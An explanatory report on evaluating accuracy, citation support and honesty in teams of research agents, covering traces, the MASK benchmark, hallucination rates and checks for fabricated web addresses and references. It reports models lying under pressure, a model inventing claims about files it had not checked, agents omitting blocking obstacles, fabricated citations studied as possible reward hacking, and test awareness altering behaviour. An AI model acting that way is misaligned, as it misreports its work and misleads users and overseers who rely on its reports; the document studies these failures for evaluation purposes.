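# Measuring factual accuracy, citation accuracy and honesty in teams of language-model agents

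## How a team of language-model agents produces a cited answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. An agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and tools, such as web search, inside a larger system. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". This means the agent calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step.

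Deep research is a task well suited to several agents working together. A user asks an open question, and the system searches, reads and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI tells developers that its deep research models can draw on hundreds of sources for one report and may take tens of minutes. Few readers will repeat that work, so they rely on the citations. But they can't tell from a citation alone whether its source supports the sentence, contradicts it or doesn't exist.

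People who measure how trustworthy such a report is ask whether each statement is true, whether its sources support it, and whether the agent honestly reported what it had found. The answers can differ, largely because of how the agents produce the report.

### From question to report

Suppose an official asks a deep research system whether cycling is growing in their city. The question goes first to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others and usually writes the final report. The orchestrator splits the question into tasks, perhaps one on traffic counts and another on travel surveys. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system in which each task consists of a search query and a short note on what to look for in the results. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's account of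 its Research product, short, vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led some agents to misread the task and others to repeat each other's searches.

A searcher then runs the queries, retrieves pages and often cuts them down to snippets or summaries. A researcher reads what the searcher returns and writes notes with citations. The orchestrator reads the notes, assigns more tasks if it finds gaps, and eventually stops and assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) identifies these same roles in three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which otherwise divide the work differently. Any text that one agent passes to another is a message, whether an instruction, a snippet, a note or a draft.

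The names of the roles are not standard. In MS-Agent, described in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026), the "Researcher" directs a searcher and a reporter. Câmara and colleagues use "readers" to extract evidence, an "aggregator" to merge it and a "writer" separate from the orchestrator. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), a "predictor" assigns searches to "compressors" and combines their summaries. The order of work also varies. In the system described in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026), several planning agents explore sources before anyone writes, research agents then draft whole sections in parallel, and a review of the assembled report guides local revisions. An agent's job is therefore better identified by the text it receives and passes on than by its name.

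The team also has to track the source of each statement as text passes between agents. Câmara and colleagues' system gives every piece of evidence a short code computed from the page's web address. The readers put the code in square brackets beside each snippet, the aggregator has to keep it there while merging snippets, and the writer turns the codes into a bibliography. These agents are all language models, so the citations stay correct only if each agent copies the right code next to the right statement.

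Anthropic's product instead adds citations after the report is written. The lead agent collects the findings, then a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and decides where citations belong. The other agents don't have to keep track of codes, but the citation agent has to find a source for a sentence that another agent has already written, and it could cite a page that only comes close to supporting it.

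### Why hand-overs lose things

Agents pass on summaries instead of full pages because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and, as Anthropic reports, recalls details less accurately as that window fills up. By Anthropic's figures, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it reads 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the summary is over 96% shorter than the original text.

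Most of that loss is intended. The summary should leave out cookie notices and the nine pages that turned out to be about another city. But the agent writing it has to decide what matters before anyone knows what the final report will claim. In its advice on condensing an agent's working history, Anthropic warns of losing "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Qualifiers such as "counted", "provisional" or "in this city" are easy to lose because they are short and the sentence reads well without them.

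An agent that merges three notes into one sentence must also decide which of their citations to attach. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to the game of telephone, in which a whispered phrase changes as it is passed along, except that here the citations can change as well as the content. A statement may stay the same but lose its citation. It may also keep its citation while the wording changes until the cited page no longer supports it, which is harder to notice because the link works and the page is on the right topic. The next agent often sees only the message and not the page, so it cannot tell what the previous agent left out.

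Some designs reduce this copying. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work to files and pass the lead agent only a reference to it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that shared notes through a database while working on a mathematical proof. A note in a shared database is still a message, even without a specific recipient. Storing it protects it from further paraphrase, but an agent that opens it later reads the note and not the original page, so it misses whatever the first summary left out.

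### The trace

A trace is the stored log of every message, search and retrieved page in one run of a team. Some developers call it a transcript or trajectory, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. The log needs to be compared with the world because an agent's statements in it may be false. In the guide's example, an agent may finish by telling a customer "Your flight has been booked", but an evaluator has to check the booking database to see whether a reservation exists.

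The record of a run by one of OpenAI's deep research models includes each web search, each page the model opened, each text search within a page, and the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, the system stores each citation as the start and end positions of the cited passage in the answer, plus the source's title and web address. A program can therefore match every cited passage to its source, but this doesn't establish whether the source supports the passage.

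A team's trace has more layers than a single agent's. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces by hand, describes them as containing decisions, delegations, tool calls and responses, which may be nested inside one another. For instance, the orchestrator's delegation of the traffic-count task might contain the researcher's whole run, including several searches.

If the trace holds only the addresses of web pages, it may not be enough to recover what the agent read, because pages change, disappear and move behind paywalls. Chen and Bao's system keeps the address, title, raw content and time of update for every source it uses. Hirsch and colleagues took the pages from the log instead of fetching them again. They had no access to the pages behind one kind of search result in TrajectoryKit, so they left those snippets unscored.

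### An invented example

The official's question can now get an answer. The example is invented, and deliberately small. It consists of three pieces of text:

- Source 1, a web page: "Counted cycling trips in the city rose 12% from 2023 to 2024."
- The researcher's note: "cycling rose 12% in 2024 [1]"
- The orchestrator's report: "cycling is growing 12% a year [1][2]"

The report's reference list has an entry for source 2, with a title and a web address. No such source has ever existed.

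Neither agent strays far from what it received. The page is about counted trips, while the note is about cycling in general. More counters, or counters in busier places, could raise the number of counted trips even if the amount of cycling stayed the same. The note also omits the city, though the orchestrator knows which city the official asked about. The orchestrator then turns a single rise into a continuing yearly rate. Anything that grows 12% a year doubles in a little over six years, so an official who took the sentence literally might plan for twice as many cyclists by the early 2030s, based on one comparison between two years. The extra citation also makes the claim look better supported than it did in the note.

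There are five checks to make on this example.

1. Does the source exist? Source 1 does and source 2 doesn't. A program can do much of this by comparing the reference list with the addresses in the trace, though an address that is missing from the trace may still lead to a real page, so somebody has to look.

2. Does the source support the claim? Source 1 supports a 12% rise in counted trips between two particular years. It doesn't support "12% a year". Whoever makes this check compares two texts and needs to know nothing about the city.

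3. Is the claim true? The page cannot settle this. It would take counts from more years, and probably some knowledge of how the city makes them. If trips had in fact risen by about 12% every year since 2015, the orchestrator's sentence would be true and source 1 would still not support it. A faulty counter could produce the opposite case, a sentence that matches its source exactly and is false.

4. Which agent introduced the error? This means comparing each message with what its author had to work from. The researcher dropped "counted". The orchestrator invented the yearly rate and added source 2. A checker who had only the page and the report would see that the claim had changed but couldn't tell which agent had changed it.

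5. Did any agent misreport what it had found, done or believed? By citing source 2, the orchestrator implies that somebody on the team consulted it, and the trace contains no such visit. That settles what the agents did. What the orchestrator believed is a harder matter, because a language model can generate a plausible reference without anything that deserves the name of an intention to deceive, and a log of actions won't distinguish the two cases.

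### Why the report is not enough, and why people cannot check everything

Evaluators need more than the final report, which doesn't show which pages the team retrieved, what the agents left out or where a claim changed. In *Carnot*, Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine an analyst who asks a system to summarise complaints about a company's products and receives a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. The analyst cannot tell whether the system skipped an important set of documents. In the cycling case, the searcher might have retrieved a second page showing that trips fell the year before, and the report would not show it. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends scoring the log of decisions and tool calls, which can help show why an agent failed as well as whether it did.

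Human judgement of traces is the usual standard for testing other methods, but people read traces too slowly to be the only method. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes for each sentence they compared with an agent's inputs. At that pace, one person would need nearly 17 hours to check a report with 100 cited sentences, and that covers only one step in the chain. Reading to find the cause of a failure is quicker per line. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each expert spent about 31 minutes per run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of traces with errors marked by hand, took 110 to 120 minutes per trace, including four rounds of verification.

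Research teams have mostly responded by having language models do part of the reading. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which labels more than 63,000 steps from 1,794 runs of coding agents, describes doing this by hand alone as prohibitively expensive. A model drafted the labels and cited its evidence, then human annotators reviewed the drafts and made the final decision on every label. Studies of citations often go further by having a language model, called a judge, decide whether a source supports a claim, while people check only a sample of its decisions.

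## The difference between accurate, supported and honest statements

Before scoring an agent's statement, evaluators have to decide which property to measure. The word "hallucination" is too ambiguous to specify that property, because studies use it for false claims, unsupported claims and guesses.

A claim is accurate if it is true, whatever the agent has read. It is supported by a set of sources if a reader who took those sources as true would have to accept it. A claim can be supported by one set of sources but not another. For example, a figure may follow from a page the research agent opened but not from the page it cites. A statement is honest if it matches what the agent making it found, did or believes.

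Suppose the researcher in the cycling example had written one of these notes instead.

| The researcher's note | Accurate | Supported | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city opened its first protected cycle lane in 2016." This is correct, but comes from the model's memory and cites nothing. | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Counted trips rose 12% [1]." The note copies the page exactly, but the page has a misprint for 1.2%. | No | Yes | Yes |
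| "Counted trips fell 11% [1]." The researcher mixed up two columns of a table. | No | No | Yes |
| "Counted trips rose 12% [1]." This is correct, but the researcher leaves out that it also tried to read a travel survey and the file would not open. | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition |

The research agent's note about the cycle lane is honest only if the agent doesn't pretend to have looked it up. If the agent adds a link to a page it never opened, the note is still true, but the agent has misreported what it did.

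The missing survey is harder to judge. Everything in the researcher's note is true, but an orchestrator that asked for both the counts and the survey will probably assume that the survey raised no problem. The researcher is honest in the narrow sense of saying nothing it disbelieves, but not in the wider sense of also mentioning failures and doubts that the reader would need to know about. Most tests of honesty use something close to the narrow sense, since a contradiction is much easier to score than an omission.

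### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

To catch a model contradicting its own beliefs, an evaluator needs an independent way to find out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to answer otherwise. This definition avoids the question of whether language models believe things the way people do. The test has three steps.

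1. The evaluator gives the model a scenario in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide. Each scenario turns on a proposition with a known answer, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions there are two further related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
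3. A judge reads each response and extracts the answer it gives to the proposition. A program then compares the answers.

A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that believes it was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest, while a model that knows the true rate and writes 4% in a press statement is accurate but lying. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* points out that a speaker can also lie by saying something true, if the speaker believes it to be false.

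The honesty score is 1 minus the share of scenarios in which the model lies. In 2025, Ren and colleagues found lie rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). At least for those models, an accuracy score was not a substitute for an honesty score.

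The top scores have since risen. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard, uses 500 private scenarios and lists scores from 42.4 to 96.3 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking, has 95.3. Anthropic includes MASK in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2. That model scored 95.4%, level with the best earlier Claude models, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card's results. In the replication preview, most of seven newer models still fit the 2025 pattern or fall below it, but two are much more honest than their computing power would predict and are also at or near the top for accuracy.

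A score of 95 means that the model lied in 5% of scenarios, not that it stated its belief in the other 95%. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief also count as not lying, and Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25–35% of responses, depending on the model. If they made up 30%, the model would have stated its belief in only 65% of scenarios. The automatic judge also makes errors. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, its results agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time, so a one-point gap between two models near the top is weak evidence that one is more honest.

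A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a different set of tests, readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes this figure from Anthropic's system card and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a high honesty score.

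MASK's scenarios also differ from ordinary research work like the cycling team's, where nobody is pressing the searcher to lie. The closest match is a group of scenarios, 27% of the private set, in which the instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. An orchestrator asked to write an upbeat report from awkward notes would be in much the same position. But Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out lies of omission, so a model could get a perfect MASK score and still never mention the survey that would not open.

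### What the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" counts

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has a factual test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models guess. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed.

Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

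It is easy to read 59% as meaning that most of the model's answers are wrong. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the rate by the share not answered correctly:

wrong answers = (1 − share correct) × hallucination rate

Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and has a rate of 59%, while another gets 50% right and has a rate of 11%. The 90% and 50% figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

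| | 90% correct, 59% rate | 50% correct, 11% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not answered correctly | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| No answer, out of all questions | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 6.2% | 9.9% |

The two models give almost the same number of wrong answers, even though one model's rate is more than five times the other's. Someone who receives an answer is better off with the model with the higher rate, because it answers more questions correctly.

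That changes if the questions get harder. If both models knew only 10% of the answers and kept the same rates, they would answer about 53% and 10% of all questions wrongly. People mostly use research agents to look for information that is hard to find, so anyone building a team still needs to consider the rate alongside the share of questions answered correctly.

A guess can be honest, as in "Probably 2016, but I haven't checked." A model that gives a different answer each time it is asked a question has no belief in MASK's sense, so nothing it says about that question counts as a lie. A guess that the model states as fact can therefore raise its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience without lowering its MASK score.

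### Whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking

An invented reference is also a guess, but it includes an author, a title and a year. The simplest explanation is that the model can't recall a real source, so it generates something that looks like one. Another possibility is reward hacking, where a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to invent them because fake sources can earn as much reward as real ones.

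Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this in four experiments, and registered the predictions and analyses before querying any model. The main study used twelve saved versions of openly available models, four from each of three model families. In each family, one was a base version, which had only learned to continue text, and the other three came from successive stages of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. The models answered 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions asked for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that don't exist.

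The first experiment tracked fabricated citations through training. On the obscure questions, the estimated chance that an answer contained one rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Fabrication rose about as fast on the well-known sources, although Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on the obscure questions, where a real answer exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With twelve versions, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three more versions raised that to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

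It is debatable how much this counts against reward hacking. A model that can't recall an obscure paper may be unable to tell it from one that doesn't exist, and a reward for looking well sourced would then have the same effect on its answers about both. I think the timing is stronger evidence against reward hacking if the reward is supposed to come from people's preferences, because most of the rise was already present after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating example answers, and before the stage that trains on preferences between answers.

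The second experiment changed only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the chance of a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The base models' rate fell because they mostly stopped citing anything, not because they were more careful. In Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, the chance rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

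In the third experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of one small model. The classifier did no better than chance on citations. A second classifier, trained on citations, would correctly rank a real and a fabricated citation about 89% of the time. So the model's internal activity differs between real and fabricated citations, but that doesn't establish that the model knows which citations are fake, and Naboulsi doesn't claim it does.

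In the fourth experiment, Naboulsi built an automatic scorer that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and had no information about whether they existed. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance, so the higher scores came mostly from having more citations.

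Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". The study compares models at different stages of training but never changes the reward, so it can't show that the reward caused the fabrication. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply two citations simply because they were asked for two. The study included no closed models from the leading companies, and the models had no search tools. Its exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a judge that caught 78% of the fabrications in a sample Naboulsi labelled alone. The judge never used the category for real works cited for claims they don't support, so the results measure whether sources exist and provide little evidence about whether they support the claims.

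The prompt experiment is the most useful part for someone designing a team of agents. An orchestrator that tells its researcher agents to "give two sources for every claim" is making a request much like the one in the experiment. Search tools may make it easier to comply honestly, but we can't tell from the study how much easier.

### Invented explanations and missing obstacles

A checker can try to look up a fabricated citation, but agents also invent facts about their own work, which can be harder to spot when they appear beside accurate results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes a case found in September 2026 while preparing an audit of how well agents answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the models under study, was also helping with the paper.

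In one session, Fable 5 presented accurate tables from the result files. It also misdescribed what one of the project's scripts did, wrongly said that the paper had no test requiring long chains of look-ups, and predicted a hostile reviewer's objections from a description of the study that it had not checked. Sánchez noticed no difference in tone or confidence between the measured numbers and the fabricated claims. When Sánchez checked the documents and challenged it, the model replied that the tables were real and that it had fabricated the other claims.

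The documents show that the claims were unfounded. The confession is weaker evidence of what the model believed when it made them, because the confession is also generated text, written in reply to a user who had just caught the unfounded claims. But whatever Fable 5 believed, it misreported what it had done, because it described files and a study design as though it had checked them. Sánchez treats the session as a single observation and doesn't estimate a rate from it.

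Leaving something out can also mislead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This resembles the travel survey example. A model can take fewer improper actions while becoming less likely to admit that it couldn't do what was asked, and a single honesty score could hide the difference.

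OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so at least some of the behaviour seems to depend on whether the model is told to report obstacles. It also varies a lot between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In a team, the next agent may have only such a summary to work from.

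### Whether honest agents make an honest team

It would be convenient if a developer could test each agent for honesty and then trust the team. The argument would be that if every agent honestly passes on what it received, the team is honest. To judge it, we need some idea of what a team can be honest about. A reasonable standard is that its report should match what its members found and did, including any failures and doubts that bear on the answer. The argument then has four premises:

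1. Every agent honestly passes on what it received, found and did.
2. The final report consists of what the agents passed on.
3. The team has no findings or doubts beyond those of its members.
4. When an agent reports honestly, the next agent learns what it knew, including how sure it was.

Therefore, the report honestly represents what the team found and did.

The first premise is complicated because agents can't pass on everything they find. A researcher asked to find the 2024 figure may honestly leave out a page showing that cycling fell in 2023. But if the orchestrator then writes that cycling is "growing", the official would have wanted to know about the fall.

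The second premise can fail when agents share the writing. In Anthropic's research product, one agent writes the report and another adds the citations afterwards. The writer believes its sentence, and the citation agent believes that the page it found supports the sentence. A reader of the combined report will assume that the sentence came from that page, though neither agent said so.

The third premise seems right, but it is of limited help because one agent may know something that the agent writing the report does not. If the searcher couldn't open the travel survey and didn't report the failure, the orchestrator may sincerely write "we found no problems with the available data", even though the trace contradicts it.

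Unmarked uncertainty undermines the fourth premise. Suppose the searcher is 90% sure that a page is about the right city, but passes it on without mentioning any doubt. The researcher assumes the city is right, is 90% sure that it has read the right column, and writes down the figure. The orchestrator assumes the figure is right and is 90% sure that it answers the official's question. If the three possible mistakes are independent, and any one of them would make the claim wrong, the chance that none occurred is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Yet the report states the claim as a fact, even though each agent had good reason to be fairly confident, given what it had received, and none said anything it believed was false.

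Whether this refutes the argument depends on what "honestly" means in the first premise. In the narrow sense, all three agents were honest, and they could all get full marks on MASK, which compares the answer a model gives with the answer it believes and ignores how sure it is. The premise is then true and the conclusion false. In the wide sense, an honest agent would have said "probably", so the first premise is false and the example no longer refutes the argument. But the developer then has to show that every agent reports its doubts and failures, which a test for lies can't establish.

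One remedy is to have agents state their confidence in each message, perhaps as part of a provenance record, and to make sure the next agent keeps it. This helps only if the stated confidence reflects how likely a claim is to be right. Sánchez asked models from six companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average confidence of 98.5 and was right 83% of the time. With irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of the wrong answers across the six models came with a confidence of 80 or more, or about half under a more lenient marking scheme. If an agent reports 98% confidence in nearly every claim, the orchestrator can't use that number to tell which claims to doubt.

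A team can also give the official an honest report even when one of its members isn't honest. For example, a researcher may cite a page it never opened, and a checking agent may then delete the claim because the trace shows no visit to that page.

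## Whether the cited source exists

A program can often catch an invented source, like source 2 in the cycling report, without any knowledge of the subject, so existence is the easiest of the five checks to automate. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as fabricated before they can report a rate, because a page may have disappeared since the agent read it, and a reference may attach invented authors to a real paper.

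### Checking a web address

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses three steps to classify web addresses as live, stale or fabricated.

1. Request the page. The program asks the web server for the page's status and, if the server refuses that kind of request, for the whole page. It presents itself as an ordinary browser, because many sites turn programs away.
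2. Read the reply. If the page loads, the address is live. If the server returns an error code such as 404 ("not found"), or the connection fails, the address is "non-resolving". Code 403 ("forbidden") doesn't count, since academic publishers often send it to programs while showing the page to people.
3. Look for an archived copy of each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is stale, meaning the page existed and has since gone. If it has none, Rao and colleagues class the address as "hallucinated", which here means fabricated.

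Source 2's address would fail to load and have no archived copy. If the city had taken down source 1 after the researcher read it, and the archive had saved a copy before then, its address would be classed as stale. The distinction matters to a developer because a stale address means the search index needs updating, while a fabricated one means the model is generating addresses it never found.

A live result doesn't prove that the cited source exists. Some sites return a page for any address, even if it is only a "not found" page, so an invented address on such a site can pass the check.

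Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a tool that automates the procedure with a more cautious rule. It checks the archive only after a 404 and labels every other error "unknown".

### Checking a reference

Many references to books and papers have no web address, so the checker has to look for a matching record in a catalogue. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI, a permanent code for a document. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are large indexes of scholarly work. The usual procedure has five steps.

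1. Split the reference into title, authors, journal, year and identifier.
2. Search the indexes for the title and score how closely each result resembles it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, required a score of at least 0.90, where the score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both titles.
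3. Rule out near misses. Two 40-character titles that differ only in the last digit of a year score 78/80, or 0.975, though they may belong to different annual reports. Topaz and colleagues reviewed every candidate by hand. *CiteCheck* (2026) instead has a language model judge whether the retrieved record matches the reference.
4. Follow the identifier and see whether it leads to the same work. In one of Topaz and colleagues' cases, a model gave the exact title of a real heart study with an identifier for a paper on orthodontics.
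5. Compare the authors, journal and year with the record.

A missing record doesn't prove that a model invented the source, because the indexes cover news articles and government reports poorly and programs often misread titles. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no match for 4.9% of references in its first search. That share fell to 1.54% after the researchers removed items that weren't academic references and corrected badly extracted titles, so more than two thirds of the initial misses were false alarms.

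A Google Scholar record does not prove that a source exists, because Google Scholar also creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay traced one nonexistent reference listed there and found that papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, had cited it. People, as well as language models, can evidently produce such references, and once a few papers have copied one, it may pass a check that relies on Google Scholar.

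### Checking what the agent retrieved

Anyone with the trace can apply a stricter test by checking whether any agent on the team retrieved the source. The checker lists every page the agents opened and every search result they received, then looks for each citation in the list, allowing for redirects and small differences between URLs. The agents may have opened the page, seen only a snippet of it in the search results, or found the reference in another document's bibliography. If the source appears nowhere in the trace, the model produced the citation from memory or by guessing. A real page that the orchestrator cited from memory would therefore fail this test but pass all the others.

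Developers can also enforce the test with a program that rejects any address not in the trace. The short codes that Câmara and colleagues attach to each piece of evidence make this simple, since the program can reject any code that matches no retrieved page. Outsiders usually see only a commercial system's finished report, so most published rates come from the weaker checks.

### Deep research agents against models with search

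The largest set of such rates comes from Rao and colleagues. They began with DRBench, which contains 100 research questions and reports that other researchers had already gathered from commercial systems. They analysed two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary web search, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses each system cited were fabricated, and between 5.4% and 18.5% were non-resolving. Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 addresses, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

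When they pooled the addresses, they found that deep research agents fabricated 10.7% and search models 4.8%. They suggest that an agent working in many steps may blend patterns from the pages it has retrieved into plausible addresses that don't exist.

However, the pooled figure mostly reflects one product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which supplied 73% of the deep research addresses. It fabricated 13.3% of its addresses, against 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models, including all of OpenAI's, which ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%. Since deep research came with more fabrication at Google but less at OpenAI, and there was only one agent from each company, the data can't establish that working in many steps causes fabrication. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may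 cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system to check.

The number of fabricated addresses in a report also depends on how many addresses the agent cites. Gemini's agent cited about 113 per report, of which around 15 were typically fabricated. OpenAI's cited about 41, of which one or two were fabricated.

Rao and colleagues' second dataset is larger, with 168,021 addresses from three models answering 2,177 expert questions, but it provides little evidence about fabrication. They took these addresses from the search results that each company's system returned, rather than from the text of the answers, and they report only how many failed to load. Overall, 8.2% failed, ranging from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. These rates mainly measure how often search tools return dead links. The "3 to 13%" range comes from the first dataset alone.

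### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Gaps in the archive inflate the fabrication rates that Rao and colleagues report, because their procedure counts a real page's address as fabricated if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it. They call the rates conservative lower bounds, but one reason they give, that gaps can make fabricated addresses look stale, gets the effect backwards. In a footnote, they acknowledge that missing copies lead to over-counting but defend the lower bound on other grounds.

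The size of this error depends on how many of the dead pages the archive had saved. If it saved a share *c* of them, then:

true fabricated rate = measured fabricated rate − measured stale rate × (1 − *c*) / *c*

The last two columns below apply this formula to Rao and colleagues' measurements. The 90% and 70% are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured the archive's coverage of these pages.

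| System | Measured stale | Measured fabricated | Fabricated if archive saved 90% | Fabricated if archive saved 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.7% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 6.6% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 4.8% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

If the archive had saved only about 65% of the dead pages that OpenAI's agent cited, the agent may not have fabricated any addresses. Gaps in the archive are much less likely to explain GPT-4o's rate. About 34 of its addresses failed to load, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If they had once been real pages, the archive would very probably have saved some of them.

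The other grounds for a lower bound are weak too. Leaving out the 403 replies probably hides few dead pages, since 99.7% of a sample that Rao and colleagues opened in a real browser belonged to working sites. In the same test, 99.1% of addresses that had returned code 429 ("too many requests") were live, as were about half of those where the connection had failed. The main procedure counts both groups as non-resolving, apart from Reddit pages that the researchers reclassified in the second dataset. It therefore labels a live page in either group as fabricated if the page has no archived copy.

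Some errors make the rates too low, as when the archive has saved a site's "not found" page at an invented address. Overall, though, the rates are estimates that may be too high, especially for systems with many stale links.

### Letting agents correct their own addresses

A program can test an address in seconds, so an agent can check its addresses before it answers. Rao and colleagues gave urlhealth to three models as a tool and asked them 435 of the expert questions. Each model could check its addresses, replace the bad ones and check again. In the final answers, the share of addresses that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

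These figures exclude the addresses that urlhealth labelled "unknown", which made up 10% to 20% of those the models proposed. In a sample of 600 unknown addresses from the main dataset, 11% were dead. If the same rate held here, dead addresses labelled "unknown" would make up about 1% to 2% of all proposed addresses, more than the experiment's headline rates.

The tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary run, the smaller GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 fabricated addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in the model's final answers were not live. A developer who gives this job to a cheap checking agent would need to test whether the agent removes the addresses that the tool flags.

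A successful correction shows only that the cited page exists. A model can replace a fabricated address with a live page that doesn't support the sentence, and the new link would still pass urlhealth's check.

### References written from memory

Fabrication is much more common when a model has no search tool. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference in full. Eight developers released the models between March 2023 and May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. For the five models first released in 2026, it was 35.3%.

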